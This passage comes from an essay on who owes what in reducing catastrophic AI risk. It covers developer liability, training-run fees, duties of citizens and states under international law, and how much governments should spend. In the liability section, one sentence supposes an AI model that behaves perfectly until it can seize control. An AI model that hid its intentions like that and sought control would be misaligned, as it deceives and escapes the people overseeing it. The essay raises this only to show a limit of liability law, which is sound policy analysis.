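This is positive only if *c* is less than *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If a dollar of training adds as much risk as a dollar of safety work removes, public money helps only if the developer moves less than 50 cents for each public dollar. If training adds a quarter as much risk, the limit is 80 cents.

Nobody knows *c*, but it probably depends on the kind of work. A developer that wants to sell its model to hospitals has to test whether it gives dangerous advice, so free public tests would mostly save it money. Its own staff can't do an independent audit or investigation, so paying for those replaces little or nothing of the developer's own spending. Friedman points out that tools for making AI behave as intended are easy to copy and therefore hard to profit from. Companies have little reason to pay for them, so public money would replace less private money than one might fear.

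The state can also recover its costs from the developer. If the developer knows it will have to repay the $300 million, it saves no money by defaulting. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance the state will collect, the bill has to be $600 million to have the same effect. But repayment removes only the financial subsidy. If unfinished safety work was delaying a release, a developer might gladly pay $300 million to have the state finish it sooner, so the state may also need to impose a waiting period before release.

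### Damages for near misses

After a catastrophe, it will probably be too late to collect damages from the developer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts make developers pay punitive damages for catastrophes that nearly happened. A defendant pays these on top of compensation for the harm it did.

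In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a system that does a small amount of harm but could have done far more. The chance that it would kill a million people was one in 10,000, and the chance that it would wipe out humanity was one in a million. That is 100 plus 8,000 expected deaths, or $40.5 billion at $5 million per life. The developer should expect to pay this sum on average, so the rarer lawsuits are, the larger each award has to be. If half of such releases led to a lawsuit over a near miss, each award would have to be $81 billion. If only one in 50 did, it would have to be about $2 trillion, which is more than investors thought Anthropic was worth.

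The scheme therefore depends on near misses being fairly common, and Weil concedes that it can deter only large disasters associated with more likely small ones. A model that behaved perfectly until it could seize control would never lead to the lawsuit. Developers might also learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without making a large one less likely. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and replies that courts should award the most damages when preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

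Developers who think the risk is tiny might ignore the threat of damages. Weil would also make them buy liability insurance, so that they would have to convince a cautious insurer. But he understands that current policies stop at around $10 billion, far below the cost of a catastrophe. American law is another obstacle. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages.

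In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. His best argument is that a regulator has to know in advance what makes a model safe, while liability leaves the developer to work that out. A court also learns from the accident how the system failed.

### A fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate these risks consistently, and thinks that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. He would have the government charge a fee before each large training run, as follows:

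1. The government estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
2. Every year it asks experts, including the developers' own, how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power.
3. It combines the answers into a scale of fees, and no developer may train a frontier model unless it took part in the latest survey.
4. It spends the money on safety research.

For example, if a run had a one in 100,000 chance of killing ten million people, the fee would be $500 million at $5 million per life.

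Developers have an obvious reason to understate the risk, because the fee rises with it. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's own estimates when calculating its fee and make sure that most of the experts were independent. He would also pay experts more for answers that are more common than the experts predicted, such as one that 30% of them give when they had expected only 10% to give it. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same. But honest experts can still be wrong, and if their estimate of the risk is off by a factor of ten, the fee will be too.

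Weil thinks that a tax on training is too blunt, and Trout is aware of the problem. American nuclear operators paid for government coverage according to each plant's maximum power, which gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully. Trout's surveys are an attempt to avoid this problem, but a fee that depends mostly on computing power would still be blunt.

The developers would help choose which research the fees support. Under quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give a project $1 million each, it receives $16 million, of which the public fund pays $12 million. If one developer gives it $4 million alone, the fund adds nothing. This favours research that many companies find useful. The subsidy comes from developers' fees rather than from taxpayers, but the research it supports may still speed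 up development of the next model.

### Making rivals pay

If one company caused more damage than it could pay for, Friedman would require the other developers to cover the excess, each in proportion to how risky it was. Regulators could estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue. In a shorter article, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman compares the arrangement to the associations through which American insurers cover the debts of an insurer that fails. Companies would have a reason to watch each other and share safety tools, because a rival's disaster would cost them money.

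A reckless company might take more risks if it knew that others would pay. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the company spend all its own money first, and he also suggests treating what the others pay as loans that it must repay. Making careful companies pay for a reckless one is still unfair to them. But they helped to create a dangerous industry and profit from it, so it seems right that they should cover each other's shortfalls before someone like a schoolteacher, who did not create the risk, has to contribute more.

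The scheme would not cover the largest disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Four developers worth $1.5 trillion each could pay at most $6 trillion between them, and probably much less once investors began selling their shares.

Of the three proposals, only Trout's would raise money for prevention before anything went wrong. Damages for a near miss would normally go to the injured party that sued, and payments under Friedman's scheme would go to the victims of a catastrophe. The prospect of either might still persuade developers to spend more on safety. Trout's fee is the best way to repay a state that did work others should have done, provided the government uses some of it to cover work already done. A state with no frontier developer of its own would have to rely on another government to collect the fee, or charge developers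 for access to its market.

### Whether to press the developers first

David Owen, whose work on refugees Stemplowska discusses, thinks it is permissible to coerce states into doing their own share, as long as this doesn't make the overall effort less effective. That suggests pressing the developers before asking others to cover their share, which is fairer and can also be cheaper. If spending $10 million on enforcement had a 50% chance of making the developer pay its missing $300 million, it would raise $150 million on average, compared with only $10 million worth of safety research if the money were spent on that directly.

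Another reason to put pressure first is that a developer that skimps on safety may be adding to the danger every month, whereas a bystander who refuses to save a drowning child puts no more children in danger. A government with authority over that developer can order it to stop a dangerous training run instead of making the run safe at public expense. Others then have less slack to take up, because there is less risk to reduce.

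Pressure takes time and can fail. The state should not wait for a court to rule against a developer before it stockpiles masks or trains inspectors, since both take years and would be useful whatever the court decided. Non-creators who have no power over the developers can still complain. Finley thinks that people who took up the slack should complain on their own behalf as well as for the victims, because talking only about the victims partly excuses the defaulters. He adds that having to complain is itself an unfair burden. A state that steps in should therefore announce beforehand that it will charge for its work, and record what it spends.

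## Private citizens, and contributions too small to matter alone

When a developer defaults, a state can replace some of the missing money, but a schoolteacher can't. If she gives $10 to a campaign for compulsory testing, the campaign will have almost exactly as much influence as before. If she votes for a candidate who supports testing, he will almost certainly win or lose by more than one vote. She may conclude that she has no duty to do either, because neither would change the outcome.

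*Filling Collective Duty Gaps* discusses the same problem in climate ethics. Millions of people drive, fly and eat in ways that together will harm millions of children, but each trip or meal seems permissible because it does so little harm and the person gets so much from it. The paper calls the result a collective duty gap, because somebody ought to remedy the harm but no member of the group did enough harm to owe anything. Its claim is that a single flight has too small an effect to outweigh the burden of giving it up, not that the flight has no effect. The teacher's objection could likewise mean either that her contribution does nothing or that it does too little to be worth making. Which of these is true, if either, depends on how people's contributions combine.

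### Contributions that add up

Some benefits grow in proportion to the contributions made. In an earlier example, each of the state's ten million inhabitants paid $10 toward a testing body that saved 8,000 lives in expectation. If every dollar buys the same amount of testing, the teacher's $10 saves 0.0008 lives in expectation, which is $12,500 per life, the same as for the whole programme. Anyone who thinks the programme is worth its cost can't reject her contribution just because it saves so little, since her share of the cost is proportionally small.

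In practice, the testing body can only hire whole inspectors. If an inspector costs $100,000, about one $10 gift in 10,000 completes a salary and the rest change nothing. As long as the teacher has no idea how close the body is to its next salary, her gift has a one in 10,000 chance of adding an inspector, so on average it achieves as much as if each $10 paid for a ten-thousandth of an inspector's work.

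### The chance of being decisive

Other contributions matter only if enough people make them. Suppose the teacher's union branch has ten members, and the union will lobby for compulsory testing if at least six of them ask for it in writing. Her letter changes the union's decision only if exactly five of the other nine write.

In general, let T be the number of contributions needed and n the number of other people, each of whom contributes with probability q, independently of the rest. Her chance of being decisive is

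C(n, T−1) × q^(T−1) × (1−q)^(n−T+1)

The first term is the number of groups of T−1 people that could form among the other n. The second is the probability that everyone in such a group contributes, and the third is the probability that no one outside it does. For the union branch, n = 9, T = 6 and q = 0.5, which gives 126 × 0.5⁵ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.25.

A chance of that size can easily justify a contribution. Suppose the lobbying would do $1,000 worth of good and the letter takes $100 worth of the teacher's time. She should write if her chance of being decisive is above 10%.

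| Chance that each colleague writes (q) | Chance that her letter is decisive | Expected good it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7% | $17 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $246 |
| 0.9 | 0.7% | $7 |

So she has good reason to write when the result is in doubt, and little reason when her colleagues are nearly certain to fail or to succeed without her.

Suppose the state holds a referendum on compulsory testing, five million other people vote, and the proposal needs 2,500,001 votes. If each of the others votes yes with a probability of 0.5, her chance of being decisive is about one in 2,800. If the probability is 0.49, her chance has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. But nobody knows this probability that precisely before a vote. If she knows from polls only that it is between 0.45 and 0.55, all totals from 2.25 million to 2.75 million yes votes are about equally likely. Her vote is decisive at only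 one of these 500,000 totals, so her chance is about one in 500,000.

Suppose the law would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Her vote has a one in 500,000 chance of securing the law, so it would save 0.016 lives in expectation, worth $80,000 at $5 million per life. Her own safety gives her almost no reason to vote, because the law is worth only $5 to her and her vote is so unlikely to secure it. She has a strong reason to vote only because the law would also protect billions of other people.

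That figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If the law lowers the risk by only one in 10 billion, her vote is worth $8. She might also be wrong about the law's effect. If she is 55% sure that it would lower the risk and thinks that otherwise it would raise the risk by the same amount, the value of her vote drops from $80,000 to $8,000. And if polls show that only 30% to 40% of voters support the law, her chance of deciding the result is practically zero. Her vote could still matter a little, since politicians may bring back a proposal that lost narrowly and drop one that lost badly, but that effect would be hard to quantify.

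### Can the public have a duty?

This arithmetic can keep everyone from acting. If each union member expects the others not to write, none of them has enough reason to write, even though ten letters would have succeeded. It makes sense to say that a union branch with a chair and a vote had a collective duty and failed in it. That is harder to say of "the public", which has no chair and never votes on what to do as a body.

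In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins argues that only agents can have duties, and that a group needs a certain structure to be an agent. If only an organised group could do what is needed and no such group exists, individuals have *collectivisation duties* to take steps toward forming one. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act. Collins's book *Group Duties*, reviewed by Gendreau (2020), distinguishes three kinds of group. A collective, such as a state, has a shared way of making decisions. A coalition, such as everyone who wants lower emissions, has a shared goal but no shared way of making decisions. A combination, such as the people who happen to be walking down a street, has neither.

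In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins accepts that unorganised groups can do things that none of their members could do alone, the way a mob can storm the Capitol. She thinks humanity can probably limit global warming but has no obligation to, because obligations exist to guide decisions and humanity as a whole can't make decisions.

Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, agrees that a crowd is not an agent but thinks its members can hold a duty jointly. Suppose five strangers come across a car crash, and none of them could save the driver alone. Two warn the traffic, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. It would be odd to say that none of them had a duty to save him, and odder to say that the group had become a new agent with that duty. The five held it jointly. But people can hold a duty jointly only if they can form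 a common goal and have some idea of what the others will do, which rules out humanity as a whole.

Bill Wringe goes furthest, arguing in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* that even the world's whole population can have an obligation, as long as the obligation requires something of its members. He suggests that the German people may have had a responsibility in 1945 to bring Nazi officials to justice. No individual German could put anyone on trial, and there was no working German state to do it, but individuals could have a duty to help set up a state with just courts. He compares this to a theatre, where children ought to be quiet and their parents have to make sure they are. Schwenkenbecher replies that parents can have a duty to teach their children manners but not a duty that somebody else be quiet.

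Wringe adds in *Collective Obligations* that we sometimes need a group's obligation to explain its members' obligations. That seems to fit the order in which people reason, since the teacher would see no point in helping to set up a testing agency unless she already thought testing had to be done. But the need for testing could explain her duty just as well without a duty that everyone holds jointly, so Collins's simpler account seems enough.

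In practice, all three would tell the teacher to help organise people. She is also better placed than the Germans of 1945, because her state already exists and can make decisions. Collins says in *Beyond Individualism* that the duties of a rich and powerful state give its citizens *membership duties* to help fulfil them. Most of the teacher's duties are probably of this kind. The international case is harder, because no organised body can yet bind every state with a frontier developer. Citizens who help create one can't guarantee that it will do its job, since, as Schwenkenbecher points out, no single member controls what a group does once it has formed.

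### When others won't join

Schwenkenbecher argues that a person must contribute until she has reason to believe that the goal has been reached or that too few others will do their share. But if three people each announce that they won't help, each gives the other two an excuse, so she thinks people must first make a reasonable effort to persuade the others. If each says only "I will if you will", they could all wait forever. She therefore borrows Robert Goodin's solution, in which each also promises to act if the others have made that conditional promise.

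A campaign can do something similar with money by asking people to pledge $50 each and collecting only if 100,000 sign. The teacher would then lose nothing if too few people joined, and her pledge would give others a reason to sign.

*Distributing Collective Obligation* is stricter, arguing that reasonably believing others will default is not enough to release anyone from their duty. Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, is more lenient. She thinks that people have no duty of justice to act when others' failures make their share of reform pointless, which means that individuals have the weakest duties of justice where institutions are worst. But they may still owe help as a matter of beneficence, the duty to do good with their own resources. This result is more useful for AI. If a testing law has no chance this year, the teacher need not keep campaigning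 for it, but she still has reason to do something that works without a majority, such as giving to a laboratory that tests models. Schwenkenbecher similarly argues that bystanders who can't overpower an attacker without help should at least call the police.

### Experiments on shared disasters

Researchers use a game called the collective-risk dilemma to study whether people do their part. In the original version, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008, six players started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds they put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everybody kept the money they hadn't contributed. If it didn't, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) reports that most groups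 failed, and that even at a 90% risk only about half succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that players contributed more when the risk was high, but that most groups fell just short, which is the worst way to fail because the players had paid for most of the protection and got none of it.

The payoffs explain part of this. If everyone paid a fair share of €20, each player kept €20. If nobody paid, each kept an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying therefore made the group better off only when the risk was above 50%. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which has language models play a similar game, gives the same cut-off.

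Vicens and colleagues repeated the 90% version with 324 people at a fair in Barcelona in 2015. In half of the treatments everybody started with €40, and in the others the six players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. Every group reached the target by paying more than their fair share in the early rounds. But players who started with €20 gave about 71% of their money, while those who started with €60 gave about 47%, which was still about twice as many euros.

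Whether that was unfair depends on the standard. If everyone should give the same percentage, each player owed half, so the poorest gave too much and the richest slightly too little. If everyone should give €20, the poorest gave too little, though €20 was all they had. If everyone should end up with the same amount, the poorest owed nothing. Vicens and colleagues prefer equal percentages because that leaves the players as unequal as they were before the game, but it is not obvious why a fair scheme should preserve an inequality that the experimenters assigned at random.

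Groups did less well in other experiments with unequal wealth, which Vicens and colleagues summarise. Tavoni and colleagues found that inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, but that letting players announce their intentions helped. In a later study by Milinski and colleagues, rich players made up for what the poor didn't contribute when there was an intermediate target, but groups reached that target more often than the final one. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that people cooperated less when the rich were also less at risk. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, which used groups of 3, 7 and 11, reports that even very limited communication helped.

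These results suggest that citizens are more likely to act if they know what others intend, and that people with money may do less if they think they can escape the danger. But the games are much easier than AI policy. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* analyses games that lasted 28 days, but even in those, six players had a fixed target of 300 points a day. Nobody knows how much safety work would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, and millions of citizens can't watch one another's contributions.

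The games also don't show what people owe. Even if half the groups fail, their members may still have had a duty to pay, just as people who evade tax still owe it. The players also risked only their own group's money. If six people knowingly accept a 10% chance of losing €40 each, they wrong nobody, whereas citizens who ignore AI risk leave other people in danger too. The experiments do help estimate how likely others are to join in, which affects the value of q and, on Schwenkenbecher's view, when a person may give up.

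### What a citizen could owe

The teacher should first learn enough to avoid doing harm. In the referendum, her vote would be worth twice as much if she were 60% sure about the law instead of 55%. A few hours of reading before an election could make her that much surer, though a government that keeps its test results secret has little reason to blame her for voting uninformed.

A private citizen should usually vote, and take AI into account when she does. She has one vote for many issues, so she may reasonably reject a candidate who has a good plan for AI but a terrible one for hospitals.

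Writing to an official may do more than voting because far fewer people do it. Suppose a legislator will ask for a hearing on AI testing if 12 constituents write to her. If 40 other people are each 25% likely to write, the teacher's letter has about a 13% chance of being decisive. The legislator may ignore all the letters, but writing one takes only half an hour.

Giving money is the contribution most likely to add up smoothly. Schwenkenbecher, in *Massively shared obligations*, now thinks that scattered citizens can share duties through distributive action, in which people who never meet follow a common plan. For example, TikTok users booked tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa and stayed away to leave seats empty. Most problems are harder than this, but existing organisations can show people which part to play. She thinks citizens can reduce global problems this way and do some of what powerful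 actors leave undone, but not that they must solve them.

Valentini's list of ways to press for reform also includes strikes and civil disobedience. These are much more demanding, and a citizen who isn't sure which policy would make AI safer has good reason to start with something milder.

Because the duty is imperfect, the teacher may choose among these contributions. She could give $50 one year and spend the next year's spare time helping a candidate. She can give most of her money to malaria nets without justifying each donation. If her mother falls ill, she may do nothing for a while, but she can't put off contributing forever.

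The teacher's choices also narrow once other people rely on her. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* bases the duties of group members on commitments they make to one another, and says that people who make none may owe nothing on this ground. Commitments can't be the only source of duties to help, since a stranger at the roadside should help despite having promised nobody anything. But a commitment does make a vague duty definite. If the teacher tells her union branch that she will bring the petition on Tuesday, she then has a duty to bring it that day.

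## What governments owe

The schoolteacher can collect signatures for a testing agency, but only a government can set one up and make developers cooperate with it. A laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can publish it, while a government can order the developer to fix it and can fine or close the company if it refuses. Governments can also tax, so nobody has to guess whether the others will pay. This removes the worry that kept the union members from writing their letters.

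States also have a standing duty to protect their people, whereas a passer-by has a duty to rescue only when he happens upon the pond. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are obliged to obey a government only as long as it can protect them. States also owe this protection because they forbid people to protect themselves in many ways. If the teacher thought a developer was about to run a reckless test, she could not lawfully break into the data centre to stop it. A government that rightly forbids this takes on the job of checking the test.

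This moral argument applies to every state, including the mid-sized one, which added almost nothing to the risk. Whether states also have a legal duty is more contested.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument has six steps:

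1. Advanced AI might kill everyone, and experts disagree about whether the threat is real.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. The principle covers dangerous technologies in general, not just pollution.
4. Under human rights law, states must protect people's lives against private companies and natural disasters as well as against their own officials.
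5. Courts and UN bodies have extended this duty to grave threats that are uncertain or years away.
6. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and regulate the companies that develop it.

The second step comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992 and which refers only to "cost-effective measures". Druzin and colleagues also need the human rights steps because it can be hard to find an international court with authority to hear a complaint about precaution alone, whereas human rights treaties have their own courts and committees. The right to life does not bind companies directly, but it can affect them through a state's duty to regulate. That duty would include licensing and supervising dangerous activities, making companies take practical safety measures, and giving victims a remedy. Druzin and colleagues leave open what the rules for AI should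 be.

### Whether precaution is binding

The second and third steps are weaker than they look in the list, and Druzin and colleagues cite several authorities that weaken their own argument. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, ruling on hormone-treated beef, said that the precautionary principle still had no authoritative formulation outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel on genetically modified crops said that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised it as a general principle.

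Later rulings have given more support to precaution. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend toward making it part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. They said that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". But that case also concerned environmental damage. European Union courts have applied precaution to the safety of new health and consumer products, though their rulings bind only EU members. Extending precaution to AI is therefore a reasonable proposal but not settled law.

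It is also unclear what the principle permits or requires. On a weak reading, which Druzin and colleagues attribute to the international lawyer James Crawford, it permits a state to regulate before the evidence is complete but does not require it to. On a strong reading, it requires whoever creates a possible danger to prove that the activity is safe. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in this way in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

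Druzin and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to AI developers, since they have the most information, and would keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood". Nobody fully understands any large model, so this rule would ban harmless products along with dangerous ones. A more sensible rule would require developers to show that particular safeguards work, such as those meant to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

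Even the weak reading would help the mid-sized state. Suppose the state barred an American AI model from its market as unsafe, and the United States called the ban an unfair trade barrier. In a 2001 ruling about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. The state would still have to comply with its trade treaties, but it would not have to wait for most experts to agree that the model was unsafe.

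### How real the risk must be

In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights limited the duty to protect particular people to cases where the authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk" to their lives. No risk of AI catastrophe yet meets that test. Druzin and colleagues reply that the test concerns threats to particular individuals, and that the court has applied a broader test to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.

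They also cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which says states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. When islanders complained that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas, the Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away. But it found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act, so the case gives the argument only limited support.

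The most important European climate ruling supports the argument that the right to life obliges governments to reduce catastrophic AI risk less strongly than one might expect. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 women with an average age of 73 complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The association won under the right to respect for private and family life. The court called it "more questionable" whether the right to life applied and left that undecided. It explained that the right to life would require a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close in place and time. But it added that the principles under the two rights are largely similar.

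The evidence for climate change was also much stronger than the evidence for an AI catastrophe. The European Court of Human Rights relied on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings no government in the case disputed. There is no comparable set of undisputed findings on AI risk. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave each of the 24 kinds of risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with pragmatic precautions. The same study mentions an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

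Opinions like these, together with the July breach, seem enough to give states a duty to investigate, test and prepare. A court would need more evidence before it ordered a government to ban a kind of model. The climate cases give some support to the idea that a state's duty should depend on the strength of the evidence. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called the required standard of care "stringent" after noting that the danger to the climate is "indisputably established". By that reasoning, the standard for AI should be lower now and rise if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

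Citizens might not get a hearing at all. The European Court of Human Rights does not hear complaints on behalf of the public at large, and it rejected the complaints of the four women who had also applied as individuals. It accepted the association's complaint because of special features of climate change, such as the burden on future generations.

In one respect, AI is an easier case than climate change, because frontier models come from a handful of known companies. The European Court of Human Rights refused to apply its older pollution rulings directly to climate change because greenhouse gases come from countless ordinary activities rather than one identifiable source. For a government with a frontier AI company in its territory, the older rulings about licensing and inspecting dangerous sites may be a better guide than the climate ruling.

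### Small contributors and limited means

Switzerland argued that its share of world emissions was small and that one country could do little about a global problem. The European Court of Human Rights answered that each state has its own share of responsibility, which depends on its capabilities, and can't excuse itself by pointing to others. The Court also held that no one has to prove that the harm would not have happened if the state had acted. It is enough that reasonable measures had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

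The International Court of Justice reached a similar result by different reasoning. It held that states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that takes proper care but fails to prevent the harm has not broken this duty. Proper care depends on a state's capabilities and may include precautionary measures, risk assessments and consulting other states. *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States' legal obligations*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that states must also regulate private companies as part of this duty. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole.

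The European Court of Human Rights gives states little freedom over whether to set adequate targets but a lot over how to meet them. It expects a timetable, intermediate goals, regular updates and evidence of progress. The International Court of Justice answered a general question from the UN General Assembly and did not judge any particular country. Its opinion is not binding, though Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance.

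Neither court excuses a small contributor, but both start from the fact that every state emits greenhouse gases, whereas the mid-sized state adds very little to AI risk. The "real prospect" test is the most useful part of the rulings for that state. A testing body that could keep an unsafe model out of the country's hospitals would pass the test, but a parliamentary motion urging foreign developers to be careful probably would not.

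States must also keep people informed. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to give the public access to the conclusions of relevant studies and a way to have their views taken into account. Applied to AI, this would mean publishing the results of safety tests, perhaps without details that criminals could use.

Winning in court does not guarantee that a government will act. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the committee supervising the judgment found that Switzerland still had not done enough and asked for another report in 2026.

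### Danger from across the border

Most states face AI risk from companies in other countries. For such cases, Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said in 2017 that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant environmental damage to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights is more cautious and treats a state's human rights duties as mainly territorial.

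The International Court of Justice speaks of harm to the environment, which would not usually include a nerve-agent attack planned with an AI's help. But the court traced the duty to its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, which had nothing to do with pollution. Albania had failed to warn British warships about mines in its waters, and the court held it responsible for the damage and deaths. If American officials knew that a developer was about to release a model that could help anyone make a nerve agent, and did nothing, the United States would be in a similar position. This is harder to say if the officials did not know but could have found out.

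The state on the other side of the border has duties too. As Druzin and colleagues point out, the duty to protect life applies even to natural disasters, so it doesn't depend on who or what created the danger. A state that can't repair a neighbour's dam upstream can still install flood sirens. Similarly, the mid-sized state can stockpile masks and protect its power grid from cyberattacks.

A government can also ask another country for information about risks that originate there. In 2001 the Law of the Sea tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant, because "prudence and caution" required it. A government without frontier AI developers could similarly ask the United States about the risks of frontier AI, even if no court could compel an answer.

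### How much is worth spending

The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much a country should spend to reduce the risk from AI. According to Gilson (2026), he worries about two disasters. The wrong people could gain the power to kill everyone, perhaps with an AI-engineered virus, or AI itself could wipe out humanity, perhaps without malice.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the around $10 million that the US government will spend to save a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces it. Jones therefore built a model in which people give up some consumption now to improve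 their chances of being alive to consume later. Under most of the assumptions he tried, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people cared nothing about future generations.

The model's results vary a great deal with its assumptions. According to *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a summary by the investor Klement, one version justifies spending four times the American defence budget. The figure drops to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half as large, or to 5.9% if safety work can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half. It rises to 29.5% if people also value their children's and grandchildren's lives.

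A simpler calculation shows why so much depends on how well safety work works. Suppose everyone in a country faces a 1% risk of death from AI, GDP is $90,000 a head, and the remaining risk halves every time the country spends another *h* dollars per person. After spending *x* dollars per person, the risk is 1% × 2^(−*x*/*h*). With each life valued at $10 million, the country should stop when one more dollar per person would lower each person's risk by less than one in 10 million. That point is

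*x* = *h* × log₂(69,300 ÷ *h*)

as long as *h* is below $69,300. Above that, the first dollar already costs more than it is worth.

| Cost of halving the risk, per person (*h*) | Best total spending per person | Share of GDP a year, over 20 years | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $6,100 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| $20,000 | $35,900 | 2.0% | 0.29% |
| $60,000 | $12,500 | 0.7% | 0.87% |
| $80,000 | Nothing | 0% | 1% |

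A country should spend the most on AI safety when the cost of safety is moderate. If safety is very cheap, a little spending is enough, and if it is very expensive, the country should spend nothing. The size of the danger therefore doesn't justify a big budget by itself. Nobody knows how expensive AI safety is, so some of the first money should go toward finding out.

Jones's March 2025 draft compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the same GDP of $90,000 per person, that is $3,600 each. If this had removed the whole risk, the cost would have been $1.2 million per life saved, well below $10 million. The Covid response shows that people will accept large costs to avoid a risk of this size. But Covid was already killing people, and people knew that staying apart slowed the infection. Voters may be less willing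 to accept such costs when they can't see the danger and the measures may not work.

The result is also harder to apply to smaller countries. For the mid-sized state, 1% of national income is $5 billion a year. To justify spending that much at $10 million per life, it would have to save 500 of its own people in expectation, which means lowering the risk by one in 20,000 every year. Few people would expect one small state to manage that. If the state counted the lives of everyone in the world, a reduction of one in 16 million would be enough. It could also join an agreement in which many states pay, so that its people also benefit from the others' spending.

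In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, the method the transport ministry used for its crash barriers, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. If each life is valued at $10 million, a country of 340 million people could easily justify spending $100 billion to lower the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point, even if it counted only its own citizens. Shulman and Thornley reject the argument that governments should act mainly for the sake of all future generations. That argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive, so they think a democratic government can't base its policy on it.

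Public budgets are far below these figures. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, one of the best-known public bodies that test frontier models. One per cent of British GDP is about £30 billion, or 300 times as much. Even if the budget has since grown several times over, it is still a small fraction of that. Britain may not have enough good projects or qualified people to absorb £30 billion right away, but a government can't refuse a modest increase on the ground that it has already reached any plausible limit.

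### States that host frontier developers

The United States has authority over most of the frontier developers, so its actions matter more than any other government's. At the federal level, it has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and issued his own, which Druzin and colleagues quote as "clearing a path" for American leadership. Later that year, the government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests models by agreement with the companies. The accord that developers signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

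California has gone further. In 2024 its governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to assess before release whether it could cause critical harm. In 2025 he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That law is binding, but it mainly requires companies to tell the public what they are doing and lets the companies decide how much safety is enough.

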